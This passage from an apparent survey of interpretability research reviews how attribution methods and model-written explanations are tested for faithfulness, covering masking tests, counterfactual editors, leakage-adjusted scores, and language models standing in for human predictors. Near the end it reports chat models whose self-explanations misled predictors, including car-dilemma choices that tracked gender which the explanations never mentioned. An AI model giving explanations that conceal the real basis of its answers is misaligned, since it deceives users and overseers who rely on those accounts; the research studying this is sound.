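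Their own argument is that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, and explains each prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. Every score depends on the model's output for the mask token, which never appeared in this training data. That output depends largely on the model's design, its random starting weights and its training settings. Two training runs might both give "superb" a probability of 0.95, but give the mask token 0.35 and 0.85. The score of "superb" would then be 0.60 in one model and 0.10 in the other, although both give the word the same probability.

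Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words:

- cutting them out of the text;
- putting a mask token in their place;
- setting their vectors to zero;
- blocking the model's attention to them;
- averaging the model's predictions over words that another model would put there.

They removed the same random words in each way and measured accuracy, assuming that a smaller fall means a more normal-looking input. Mask tokens and blocked attention did best with both BERT and RoBERTa. Zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did. Averaging over likely words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is odd, since likely words should look the most normal. Accuracy is probably misleading here, because if a model fills in most of a review with new words, its sentiment may change and the original label may no longer be correct.

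None of the five ways solved the problem, so Hase and colleagues changed the training instead. They added copies of the inputs to every batch of training data, with 50% to 95% of the tokens removed and the labels unchanged. This lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by only 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points.

It also changed which attribution methods looked best. The table gives sufficiency on SNLI in percentage points, where lower is better. Anchors looks for a set of words that almost guarantees the prediction. Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score.

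| Method | Ordinary model | Model trained on texts with missing words |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 |

Anchors clearly beats LIME on the ordinary model but clearly loses to it on the other. Integrated gradients is far behind Anchors on the ordinary model and almost level with it on the other. Someone using the first column to choose a method would mainly learn how an ordinary model reacts to mutilated text.

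Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons across datasets and models. It searches for words that do well on the test, without using any theory of what makes a word important. This supports Ju and colleagues' second objection, because it means a method can outscore other methods by imitating the test.

The new training slightly lowers accuracy. It also produces a different model, so the attributions explain that model rather than the one someone may already be using.

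### Filling the gaps with plausible text

BERT saw mask tokens during its initial training, but most current language models learn only to predict the next token of ordinary text, so they have never seen one. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how much this matters for two versions of Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google. They fine-tuned one version on the classification task. The other was instruction-tuned, meaning it was trained to follow written requests, and had no extra training for the task.

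They calculated the probability that each model assigned to each of 200 original sentences, and counted an altered sentence as out-of-distribution if it was less probable than 99% of them. By this rule, about 1% of the original sentences also count as out-of-distribution. The table shows the percentage of film reviews that counted as out-of-distribution after their top-scored words were replaced. Each range covers three attribution methods, and the first row also covers three editors.

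| What happened to the top-scored words | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| An editor model rewrote them | 0.4–2.0 | 1.3–10.9 |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–81.4 |
| Blocked attention | 0–0.1 | 62.6–80.9 |
| Mask token | 0–0.5 | 93.3–98.5 |
| Token for unknown words | 0.6–1.8 | 97.3–99.8 |

The figures are low for the fine-tuned model even though masked sentences are equally unnatural whichever model receives them. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain that fine-tuning for one task makes a model less sensitive to the style of its input. Its probabilities are therefore a poor way to detect unnatural text.

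An editor is a second language model that fills gaps so that the text fits a given label. To train one, the researchers hid between 5% and 50% of the tokens in a sentence and had the model restore the original, given its label. They used three editors, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6 billion parameters. Their test of an attribution method then works as follows:

1. Mask the 10% of tokens with the highest scores.
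2. Ask the editor to fill the gaps so that the text fits the model's second-choice label.
3. If the model's answer doesn't change, mask 10% more and try again, up to 50%.
4. Record the percentage at which the answer changed, or 50 if it never did.

Replacing the words that a better method identifies should change the answer sooner, so a lower average is better. The table averages the published results over the three editors. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, and AG-News contains news items on four topics.

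| Method | Fine-tuned: SST-2 | IMDB | AG-News | Instruction-tuned: SST-2 | IMDB | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Gradient times input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| Erasing one word | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| SHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |
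| Random scores | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |

On the fine-tuned model, the simplest methods do best, and integrated gradients and SHAP are no better than random. On the instruction-tuned model, the best methods beat random scores by only about four points on film reviews, and none consistently beats them on news. These results may understate integrated gradients, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ran it with just five steps. The test also favours the size of the gradient, which has no sign, because the editor determines which way to push the text. Someone predicting the effect of a particular replacement would need to know the direction.

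For the instruction-tuned model, all three editors ranked the attribution methods similarly, while rankings from deletion and masking agreed poorly with one another. That is a good reason to prefer editors, but an editor may exploit a quirk of the model, for example by filling every gap with one word that turns almost any review negative. The test would then measure the quirk instead of the attribution.

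### Two repairs from 2026

Another problem with deletion tests is that they may remove different amounts of text for different methods. Some newer tests keep each word at random, with a probability equal to its score, so a method with higher scores overall leaves more of the text in place. Huang and Chan (2026) measured this on film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. The expected number of words kept ranged from 8 for one method to 80 for random scores. As a result, random scores reached 0.132 on sufficiency (higher is better in this version), while none of the six existing methods in the comparison exceeded 0.089.

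Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same share π of the m words on average:

(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

Suppose four words score 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01. Their average is 0.21, so about a fifth of the words would stay. With α = ½ the scores become 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.375 and keep the same order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve.

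After the correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both Llama and Mistral, and no method was clearly first. When the researchers removed the important words instead, their own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average for both models. For Llama, this result depends on one dataset of yes/no questions, where scores reach 2.4, compared with less than 1 on the other four datasets. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM's average ranks fourth. As Huang and Chan acknowledge, the correction also leaves the older problem in place, because the test sets word vectors to zero, which never happens in natural text.

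Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, would allow only edits that the model's training has prepared it for. They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. Agreement requires that the scores predict the effect of an edit before anyone runs it, to within a tolerance ξ:

|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

An altered input makes a valid test only if the model's training included that kind of edit. Steerling-8B was trained to restore randomly masked tokens, so it learned to treat a mask token as a position with no information.

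This definition makes prediction part of faithfulness, but the prediction is trivial for a single token. Their score for a token is the change in output when a mask replaces it, so it perfectly predicts the effect of masking that token. The test is demanding only when someone masks several tokens and predicts the effect from their separate scores. For example, if a model computes "x₁ or x₂" and both inputs are true, masking either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so both scores are 0, yet masking both changes the output. A valid edit can also be irrelevant, since readers of a heat map usually imagine replacing a word with another word, not with a mask token.

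Realistic counterfactuals nearly meet the validity condition without retraining. If a text could have appeared in the training data, the model's response to it reflects what the model learned.

### Choosing realistic counterfactuals

Whether an altered input is realistic depends on how people will use the model. Ye and colleagues justify adding a distracting sentence to a passage because a search system could easily have retrieved it with the rest. They object to masking part of a question because the result is often nonsense, and nobody has a firm expectation of how a model should respond to that. They make an exception for settings with attackers, where the model may face strange inputs.

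Mayne and colleagues name three faults in the counterfactuals of earlier studies. One is that most studies alter only one thing at a time, which can't show how a model combines several facts. The 2021 yes/no sets avoid this because one of the four versions of each passage changes both words.

Altered inputs can also be incoherent or contain irrelevant changes. Inserting random words or letting a language model edit freely causes this. When Mayne and colleagues applied one earlier method to descriptions of breast cancer patients, it produced medically inconsistent cases. One-word swaps can also produce implausible inputs. One of Ye and colleagues' swaps created a romance film about smoking, which they admit is unlikely. A probability threshold like the one Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used would probably not catch this example, because the sentence reads normally and only its content is odd.

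Lastly, an altered input is unfair if it tests knowledge outside the explanation. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The altered question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The model's answer depends on what weight it uses for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't give, so a wrong prediction would not show that the explanation was unfaithful.

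The first and last faults are hard to avoid together, because larger edits test more of the model's reasoning but bring in more that the explanation never covered. As a compromise, Mayne and colleagues turn tables of real data, such as patient records, into short descriptions, and pair each description with another from the same table that differs in at most two features. They also make sure that the counterfactuals include both correct answers. When they tested one model with limits of one, three and five features, the benefit of its explanations fell steadily as the limit rose. The same explanations will therefore score better in a study with close counterfactuals than in one with distant ones.

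Neighbours from real data are coherent, but they can't separate features that always occur together. If every senior employee in a table also earns a high salary, real neighbours can't show whether a model uses rank or salary to predict resignations. An artificial senior employee with a low salary would show this, but would be an unusual input. Real neighbours are enough to predict how the model will treat other employees like those in the table, but checking whether it relies on a forbidden feature may require the unusual case.

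### What realism costs

The most obvious drawback of writing altered inputs by hand is the labour. The hand-made HotpotQA tests have only 50 base examples each, whereas Hase and colleagues, whose deletion tests needed no writing, used 500 inputs from each of six datasets and ten trained models for each dataset. Editor models save labour, but they have to be trained. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested their editors only on classification, not on question answering, and warn that running editor models on long texts takes a lot of compute.

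Realistic edits also work for fewer inputs. Swapping a word requires a passage that states the relevant fact in a word with a sensible alternative, which excludes questions whose passages only imply the answer. Using real neighbours requires a table with many similar rows. Free text has no equivalent, because two reviews of the same film rarely differ in just two respects. For such data, Mayne and colleagues instead have a language model write the counterfactuals, with safeguards to keep them sensible.

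A realistic edit often changes more than intended, and this is its least visible drawback. One of the 2021 yes/no sets replaces "Walt Disney" with "Universal" in a passage about *Mary Poppins*. If the model's answer stays the same, the model may have failed to compare the two companies, or it may have used information from training about who made the film. One distracting sentence, written for a question about an award that Kasper Schmeichel's father won, names Robert Lewandowski, who was born in 1988, as the world's best striker in 1992. If this sentence doesn't change the model's answer, the model may have resolved the question properly, or it may have relied on correct facts about Lewandowski.

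Added sentences also move the rest of the passage. This model is sensitive to paragraph order, so its answer could change after an insertion because the old text has moved.

Harmless edits can expose some of these confounds. A researcher can insert an unrelated sentence of the same length at the same place, or replace "documentary" with "factual film", and run the model again. If the answer changes, the model is reacting to something other than the meaning of the edit, and that base example can't test the hypothesis. The control needs only one or two more runs per base example, but discarding the examples that fail will shrink a set that may have had only 50.

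## What goes wrong when a person or a language model makes the prediction?

People are a natural choice of predictor for comparing formats because they can read written explanations, lists of rules and similar examples, none of which a threshold on f can use. But people are slow and expensive, so language models now often replace them.

People and language models bring knowledge that a threshold lacks. Someone who has read many film reviews, for example, can often guess a classifier's output without any explanation. People and language models can also overlook an explanation, misread it, or find the answer stated in it. Their correct predictions are therefore weaker evidence that the explanation describes the model being explained.

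### What people gained from five kinds of explanation

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of neural networks for two tasks. One was classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other was using a table of personal details to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each test used one of five kinds of explanation:

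- LIME showed five words or table entries with their weights.
- Anchors gave a rule that makes the prediction very likely.
- The decision boundary method showed a series of small edits that ends in a different prediction.
- The prototype method showed a typical example similar to the input, with the features that made it similar.
- The composite method combined all four.

Participants predicted the same outputs twice, before and after seeing explanations. The network was wrong on half the inputs, so participants who always predicted the correct answer would score only 50%. In the test with edited inputs, the edit changed the output half the time. Participants also had to answer every question, so a method couldn't do well by explaining only a few easy cases.

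The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns pool both kinds of test, and the last two pool both kinds of data. Bold marks results with p below 0.05.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Personal details | New inputs | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
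| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |

The 95% intervals extend 8 to 13 points on either side of each figure. With 20 estimates, about one would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Two were (p = 0.014 and 0.032), but neither would remain significant after Holm's correction. The prototype method also requires its own classifier, so those participants were predicting a different network. No group repeated the test without explanations, so it is unclear how much practice contributed.

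The study is better evidence that the effects were small or hard to measure than that explanations are useless. In the test with new inputs, participants couldn't look back at the 16 examples they had studied, and some found them hard to remember, so a useful explanation could fail that test because people forgot it.

In the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and −0.23 to "sucks". An edit changed "sucks" to "bothers" but kept the positive words, so the weights suggested that the output would stay positive, and it did. Among the participants who saw LIME or prototype explanations, correct answers rose from three out of six to five out of six.

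In the other review, "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid", and the output changed from positive to negative. LIME had listed all three original words, but with weights below 0.04, so a reader had no reason to expect a change. Only seven of 13 answers were correct after readers saw the explanations. Readers were not at fault in this case, because a threshold on the same weights would also have made the wrong prediction.

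To find out whether an explanation helps people, researchers have to test them rather than ask them whether it is good. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a model's prediction. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in participants' accuracy at predicting the model's output, so the ratings gave little or no indication of which explanations helped.

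### When the explanation contains the answer

In the test with new inputs, Hase and Bansal prevented label leakage by showing the predictor explanations only for other inputs. A different solution is needed when the predictor must guess the output for the same input that the explanation covers. Suppose a question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard may be prone to, and the options are "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". If the explanation mentions being "exhausted", a predictor can pick "exhaustion" without reading the question.

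Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, measured this problem for written explanations. They trained T5, a language model from 2019, to predict another model's outputs, and sometimes hid the input or the explanation during training so that it learned to use either alone. They then recorded three things for each example:

- a is 1 if the predictor is right when it sees the input and the explanation, and 0 otherwise.
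- b is 1 if it is right from the input alone.
- k is 1 if it is right from the explanation alone, which they count as leakage.

Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) averages the uplift separately for the two values of k, then gives both groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ × [mean of (a − b) where k = 0] + ½ × [mean of (a − b) where k = 1]

The table gives an invented example with 100 inputs.

| | Inputs | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Change |
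|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation leaks | 80 | 60 | 80 | +25 points |
| Explanation doesn't leak | 20 | 12 | 8 | −20 points |
| All | 100 | 72 | 88 | +16 points |

The ordinary uplift is 16 points, but LAS is only (25 − 20)/2 = 2.5 points, because the explanations raise accuracy by 25 points when they reveal the answer and lower it by 20 points when they don't.

Hase and colleagues found real cases like this. On a set of commonsense questions, the predictor reached 92.3% accuracy with one model's explanations and 90.1% with explanations written by people. Yet the model's explanations had a LAS of −1.3, compared with 14.7 for the human ones. On SNLI, another model's explanations had a LAS of −15.8 even though the predictor's accuracy was 93.7%, mainly because the explanations that didn't leak were misleading.

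Leakage doesn't make an explanation bad. Explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on the commonsense questions and 97% on SNLI. The remaining 3% of SNLI examples determine half of the result, which is a weakness of the score. Also, k will be 1 for many explanations that reveal nothing, because a predictor that guesses between two answers is right half of the time.

Attributions are less prone to leakage than written explanations, but the choice of highlighted words can still hint at the label. In a review that calls the plot "thin" and the acting "superb", highlighting only "superb" suggests that the model predicted "positive". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* nevertheless justifies showing highlights of the test input on the grounds that they contain no additional information. A test with counterfactuals mostly avoids this problem,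 because the predictor already knows the model's answer to the base example and has to predict its answer to the counterfactual.

Leakage can also mislead people who rate explanations. Hase and colleagues found that the best predictor of a high rating from crowd workers was whether the explanation alone gave away the answer, and that ratings did not track how much the explanation improved predictions of the model's output.

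### Language models in place of people

ALMANACS, a 2023 benchmark by Mills and colleagues, uses GPT-4 as the predictor. It avoids questions with right answers because an explanation that teaches calculus could help someone predict a model's answers to calculus questions even if it contained no information about the model. Its questions are about topics such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. Each comes from a template with five gaps and 15 possible phrases for each gap, and some phrases appear only in the test questions.

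For each test question, GPT-4 received the ten most similar training questions from the same template, each with the model's probability of answering "yes" and an explanation. It received no explanation of the test question. For the two attribution methods, attention and integrated gradients, the explanation was a list of the 25 tokens with the largest absolute scores. The table gives the average KL divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities for two small open models of that time, where lower is better.

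| Explanation | Flan-Alpaca, 3 billion parameters | Vicuna, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The model's own reasoning | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No method reliably beat the control, but some individual effects were larger than the averages. Similar questions with different answers reduced the divergence from 0.19 to 0.15 for Flan-Alpaca on questions about sycophancy, while Vicuna's own reasoning raised it from 0.12 to 0.27 on questions about situational awareness.

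These results are about old models and an old predictor. They are also weak evidence about whether an attribution can predict the effect of one edit, because a test question could differ from a training question in all five gaps.

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models as predictors to compare concept-based explanations. These explanations describe a classifier's internal state using a few concepts, each summarised by words that activate it, and identify which classes each concept supports. The predictor reads a description of the task and examples of the classifier's outputs, then predicts the classifier's outputs on new texts. Explanations can accompany the description and the examples, but never the new texts.

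Explanations made no measurable difference when GPT-4o-mini was the predictor and the prompt used the real class names. Poché and colleagues suspected that the model was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts, so they replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". Explanations then produced a clear gain.

This approach is attractive mainly because it is cheap. Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. On a smaller set of experiments, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5 ranked the methods in nearly the same order, with non-negative matrix factorisation first each time. But agreement between predictors isn't enough to validate a ranking, because they may all exploit the same flaw in the test. Poché and colleagues warn that nobody has shown that people would produce the same ranking.

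### Predicting the task instead of the model

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché et al., 2026) repeated the *ConSim* experiments with attributions and written rationales added. It used six datasets and four open language models as predictors: Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 4 12B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B. Predictors given only the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, compared with 0.5 for always giving the correct class.

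These scores may be high because many of the classifier's mistakes were on texts where any model might choose the same wrong class. For example, the classes in a dataset of professional biographies included "dentist", "physician" and "surgeon". On IMDB film reviews, by contrast, predictors given only the class names gave the correct sentiment more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier on only about half of the reviews, as one would expect if they were solving the task and ignoring the classifier.

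Explanations added little. For Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4, concepts typically raised the score by one to three points. Attributions gave a significant gain only for Qwen, and rationales gave no significant gain for any of the three. With Llama, all the explanations lowered the average score.

The test also failed to separate attribution methods. One comparison used Qwen as the predictor and covered ten methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. LIME came first, but its average lead over each of the others was only 0.1 to 0.4 points, and none of the 45 pairwise differences was significant after correction. Publishing only the ranking would mislead readers, because the order is mostly noise.

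Poché and colleagues suggest that the predictors relied mainly on what they already knew about the task. Their evidence for this "shortcut hypothesis" includes the following:

- Predictions from different prompts agreed 77% to 90% of the time, even when one prompt had explanations and examples and the other had only class names.
- For "dentist", one concept method displayed sensible words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another displayed words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against the class. On the three medical professions, both methods scored 0.712.
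- Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where the predictors found the task itself harder.
- Telling Qwen to reproduce the classifier's output even when it disagreed generally lowered its score.

They then tested whether hiding the class names solves the problem. They added a baseline in which each "concept" is the name of a class, so that the explanation of "Class_0" is "surgeon". Such an explanation contains no information about how the classifier works. The baseline scored within 0.2 points of no explanation when the prompt showed the class names. When the names were hidden, it scored 2.2 points above the best real concept method and 13.8 points above no explanation.

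Hiding the class names had replaced one shortcut with another, because an explanation could now score well by revealing which label stood for which class. Poché and colleagues note that hiding the class names in the explanations too wouldn't fully solve this, since synonyms would also reveal the classes. An attribution could reveal them in the same way. If it highlights "teeth" in a text labelled "Class_0", the predictor learns what the label means, whether or not the classifier relied on "teeth".

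They recommend using several predictors and favouring the better ones, reporting effect sizes, and including a baseline that only leaks the label. They also recommend including extra examples of the classifier's mistakes, repeating the test enough times to get stable estimates, and choosing new or difficult tasks that the predictor can't easily solve from prior knowledge.

Poché and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the predictors ignored the explanations. Two prompts can lead to the same prediction because the explanation supports what the predictor would have said anyway. The explanations may also have contained little useful information. The predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, and larger models might make better use of the explanations.

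### Do people and language models agree?

A predictor that reads explanations differently from people can still measure how much information the explanations contain, but if the purpose is to find explanations that help people, its results have to agree with theirs. Mills and colleagues checked for this agreement by giving ten people the same examples as GPT-4, in 1,848 prompts. Overall, neither the people nor GPT-4 clearly benefited from any kind of explanation. This is weak evidence of agreement, because without clear differences there is no ranking to compare. On hiring decisions, rationales and attributions helped the people but not GPT-4. GPT-4 was more accurate than the people on nearly everything.

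Hase and colleagues compared T5 with people one example at a time. Three of the researchers made the predictions themselves for 600 examples. The explanation corrected T5's prediction in 159 of these, but it corrected the human's in only 50 of those 159. In most of the other 109, it made no difference to the human, often because they could already predict the output from the input alone.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, studied a model's written explanations of its answers to yes/no questions. The predictors saw a question, the model's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted the model's answer to the follow-up, first without the explanation and then with it. On average, explanations raised accuracy by about 31 points with GPT-3.5 as the predictor and 15 points with GPT-4.1. In a smaller test with explanations by GPT-4, the accuracy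 of 28 volunteers rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Much of this gap comes from a difference in the rules. The language models could decline to guess, which counted as an error, while people had to answer "yes" or "no" every time. Averaging the published results for GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning over all types of follow-up shows how much this matters for GPT-4.1:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
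|---|---|---|
| Questions it tried to answer | 64% | 81% |
| Correct among those it tried | 84% | 86% |
| Correct among all questions | 54% | 70% |

The explanations mostly led GPT-4.1 to decline fewer questions. If it had answered each declined question by coin toss, its accuracy would have been about 72% without explanations and 79% with them, a gain of 7 points instead of 16. A test that compares predictors should therefore make all of them answer every question, or report how often they answer separately from their accuracy.

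The type of follow-up question also matters, and it affected people and GPT-4.1 differently. Hong and Roth used follow-ups written by three language models and four controlled kinds of change to the original question. The table gives people's accuracy, and the change in accuracy in percentage points for both people and GPT-4.1. People saw step-by-step reasoning and justifications written after the answer, but the last column covers only step-by-step reasoning.

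| Type of follow-up | People without explanation | People with explanation | Change for people | Change for GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 | +20.5 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 | +14.9 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 | +18.0 |
| A premise reversed | 36% | 40% | +4 | +18.6 |
| Supporting facts added | 76% | 82% | +6 | +1.0 |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% | +4 | +15.1 |
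| "All" changed to "some", or similar | 82% | 84% | +2 | +23.4 |

People gained the most when the follow-up added supporting facts, which is where GPT-4.1 gained the least. GPT-4.1 had already attempted 96% of those questions without an explanation, so explanations could remove few refusals. With only 100 questions of each type, the differences between the human gains could easily be due to chance. But a researcher who used only one type of follow-up could report a gain of anywhere from 1 to 23 points for GPT-4.1 with the same set of explanations.

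When language models wrote the follow-ups, the prompt asked for a question whose answer the writer could confidently guess from the tested model's first answer. This selects questions that seem predictable to a language model. GPT-4.1 was right on about 85% of the questions it tried without an explanation, while people did little better than chance.

People and language models also often disagreed on individual predictions. GPT-3.5 matched the human's answer 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, compared with 50% for random guessing. For GPT-4.1, the published figures average 57% both with and without explanations, but explanations raised its agreement with people from 34% to 60% on reversed premises and lowered it from 66% to 48% on added facts.

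Explanations affected people's confidence much more than their accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Participants' comments suggest how an explanation can mislead. One participant noted that the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a plausible detail that turned a correct prediction into an incorrect one.

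Studies outside this field find similar limits. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that language models can show whether an effect exists and its direction, but not necessarily its size. A ranking can survive some errors in size. Suppose h is people's average score with a method and e is the amount by which a language model's score differs from it. The difference between methods A and B as measured with the language model is then:

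(h_A − h_B) + (e_A − e_B)

If people gain 4 points from attribution method A and 1 from method B, a language model that gains 10 points more than people from both will still rank A first. If it gains 5 more than people from A and 10 more from B, it will rank B first. The model ranks the methods as people do when its excess gains differ by less than the human gains do. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) derives conditions of this kind and compares 14 models with people across five studies of explanations. Agreement varied by model and task, so agreement on one task doesn't guarantee agreement on another.

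### When a score can rank attribution methods

None of these studies supports a general ranking of attribution methods for text. Hase and Bansal included too few people, Mills and colleagues found no reliable gain from either attribution method they tested, and the ten methods in the 2026 comparison were practically tied. A score from a language model could support such a ranking if the test met these conditions:

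1. The explanation doesn't give away the answer. Explaining only the base example is the simplest safeguard, together with a baseline that reveals the label and nothing else.
2. The predictor can't do well from the task alone. Researchers can check this by giving it everything except the attribution, and by scoring separately the cases where the model's behaviour is hard to guess.
3. The predictor uses what the attribution says. It should improve when it gets a correct attribution for a model whose workings are known, and lose that improvement when it gets one with shuffled scores.
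4. Each method's scores reach the predictor in the same format, with the same number of words and the same rule about declining to answer.
5. The differences between methods are larger than the noise, and the order is the same for several predictors and several kinds of altered input.

These studies most often leave out the third condition. Mills and colleagues gave GPT-4 correct explanations of a known model, but those explanations described how the model weighs its inputs, which is easier to use than a list of 25 tokens. If a predictor can't use even a correct list of tokens, we can't use its score to tell a good attribution method from a bad one.

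A ranking that meets all five conditions would still apply only to language models as readers. To recommend a method to people, researchers would also have to test people on some of the same examples and collect enough predictions to detect a difference of a few percentage points. At an accuracy of about 65%, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two separate groups requires roughly 1,400 predictions from each, assuming the predictions are independent. Hase and Bansal had between 179 and 320 predictions for each entry in their results.

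## Do explanations help predict how current chat models behave?

Most of the experiments on attributions described so far used classifiers or small language models. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether explanations help predict the behaviour of newer chat models. Predictors did better after reading the models' own explanations in one experiment, but three tools that read a model's internal state didn't help in the other. Neither experiment tested token attributions, so the results are only indirect evidence about those.

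### Explanations that models write about themselves

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 chat models that were current in January 2026, from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered two-choice questions built from seven datasets. They predicted, for example, whether a patient had diabetes, whether an employee would soon leave, and whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, asked which group of people a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. Each model also explained each answer and listed the factors that mattered most.

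Five models then acted as predictors. Each saw a case, the tested model's answer to it, and a second, similar case, and predicted the tested model's answer to the second case. The predictors did this both with and without seeing the explanation. There were 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each dataset.

Explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This closed 11% to 37% of the gap between their accuracy without explanations and 100% (the normalised gain). Within the Qwen 3 family, the normalised gain rose with every increase in model size, from 11% to 36%. The proprietary models showed no such trend, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a smaller gain (28%) than the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5 (34%).

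The gain varied more between datasets than between models. It was 43% on diabetes but only 6% on Moral Machines, where explanations from all four Gemma 3 models made the predictions worse. In a smaller test on questions about social stereotypes, the gain was 9% for Qwen 3 32B and 3% for Gemma 3 27B.

One of the car dilemmas shows how an explanation can mislead. The car could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside the car, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar reason and made the same switch. Both times, each model chose the option that killed the men, but neither explanation mentioned gender.

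Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This was true of 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. The explanations may not have caused all of these errors, because some predictors might have been wrong without reading them. Each model answered each question only once, so some apparent contradictions may be due to chance.

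The researchers also checked whether models were hiding a reliance on sensitive features. In the income questions, highly misleading explanations were no more common when the two people differed in race, sex or age. They were 1.6 times as common when the people differed in education, which suggests that models mostly have trouble describing how they weigh complicated factors. These averages can still hide individual cases. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, mainly because she was an executive, but it predicted the opposite for a Black divorced woman with the same job.

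### How much of the gain comes from the model's own account?

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one that contains no information about the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain for the three best models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference in points |
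|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour more than another model's did, even when the other model was stronger. But explanations from other families gave 88% to 95% of the gain from the model's own. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, most of the gain from step-by-step reasoning also remained when another model wrote the reasoning.

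Which model's explanation a predictor sees matters when two models give the same answer for different reasons. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a certain employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised that she was new to the company, while Sonnet emphasised her low pay and junior post for her age and degree. In a second version of the case, where she had been there longer and had a higher degree, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly anticipated a model's second answer when they had that model's own explanation, and got it wrong when they had the other model's.

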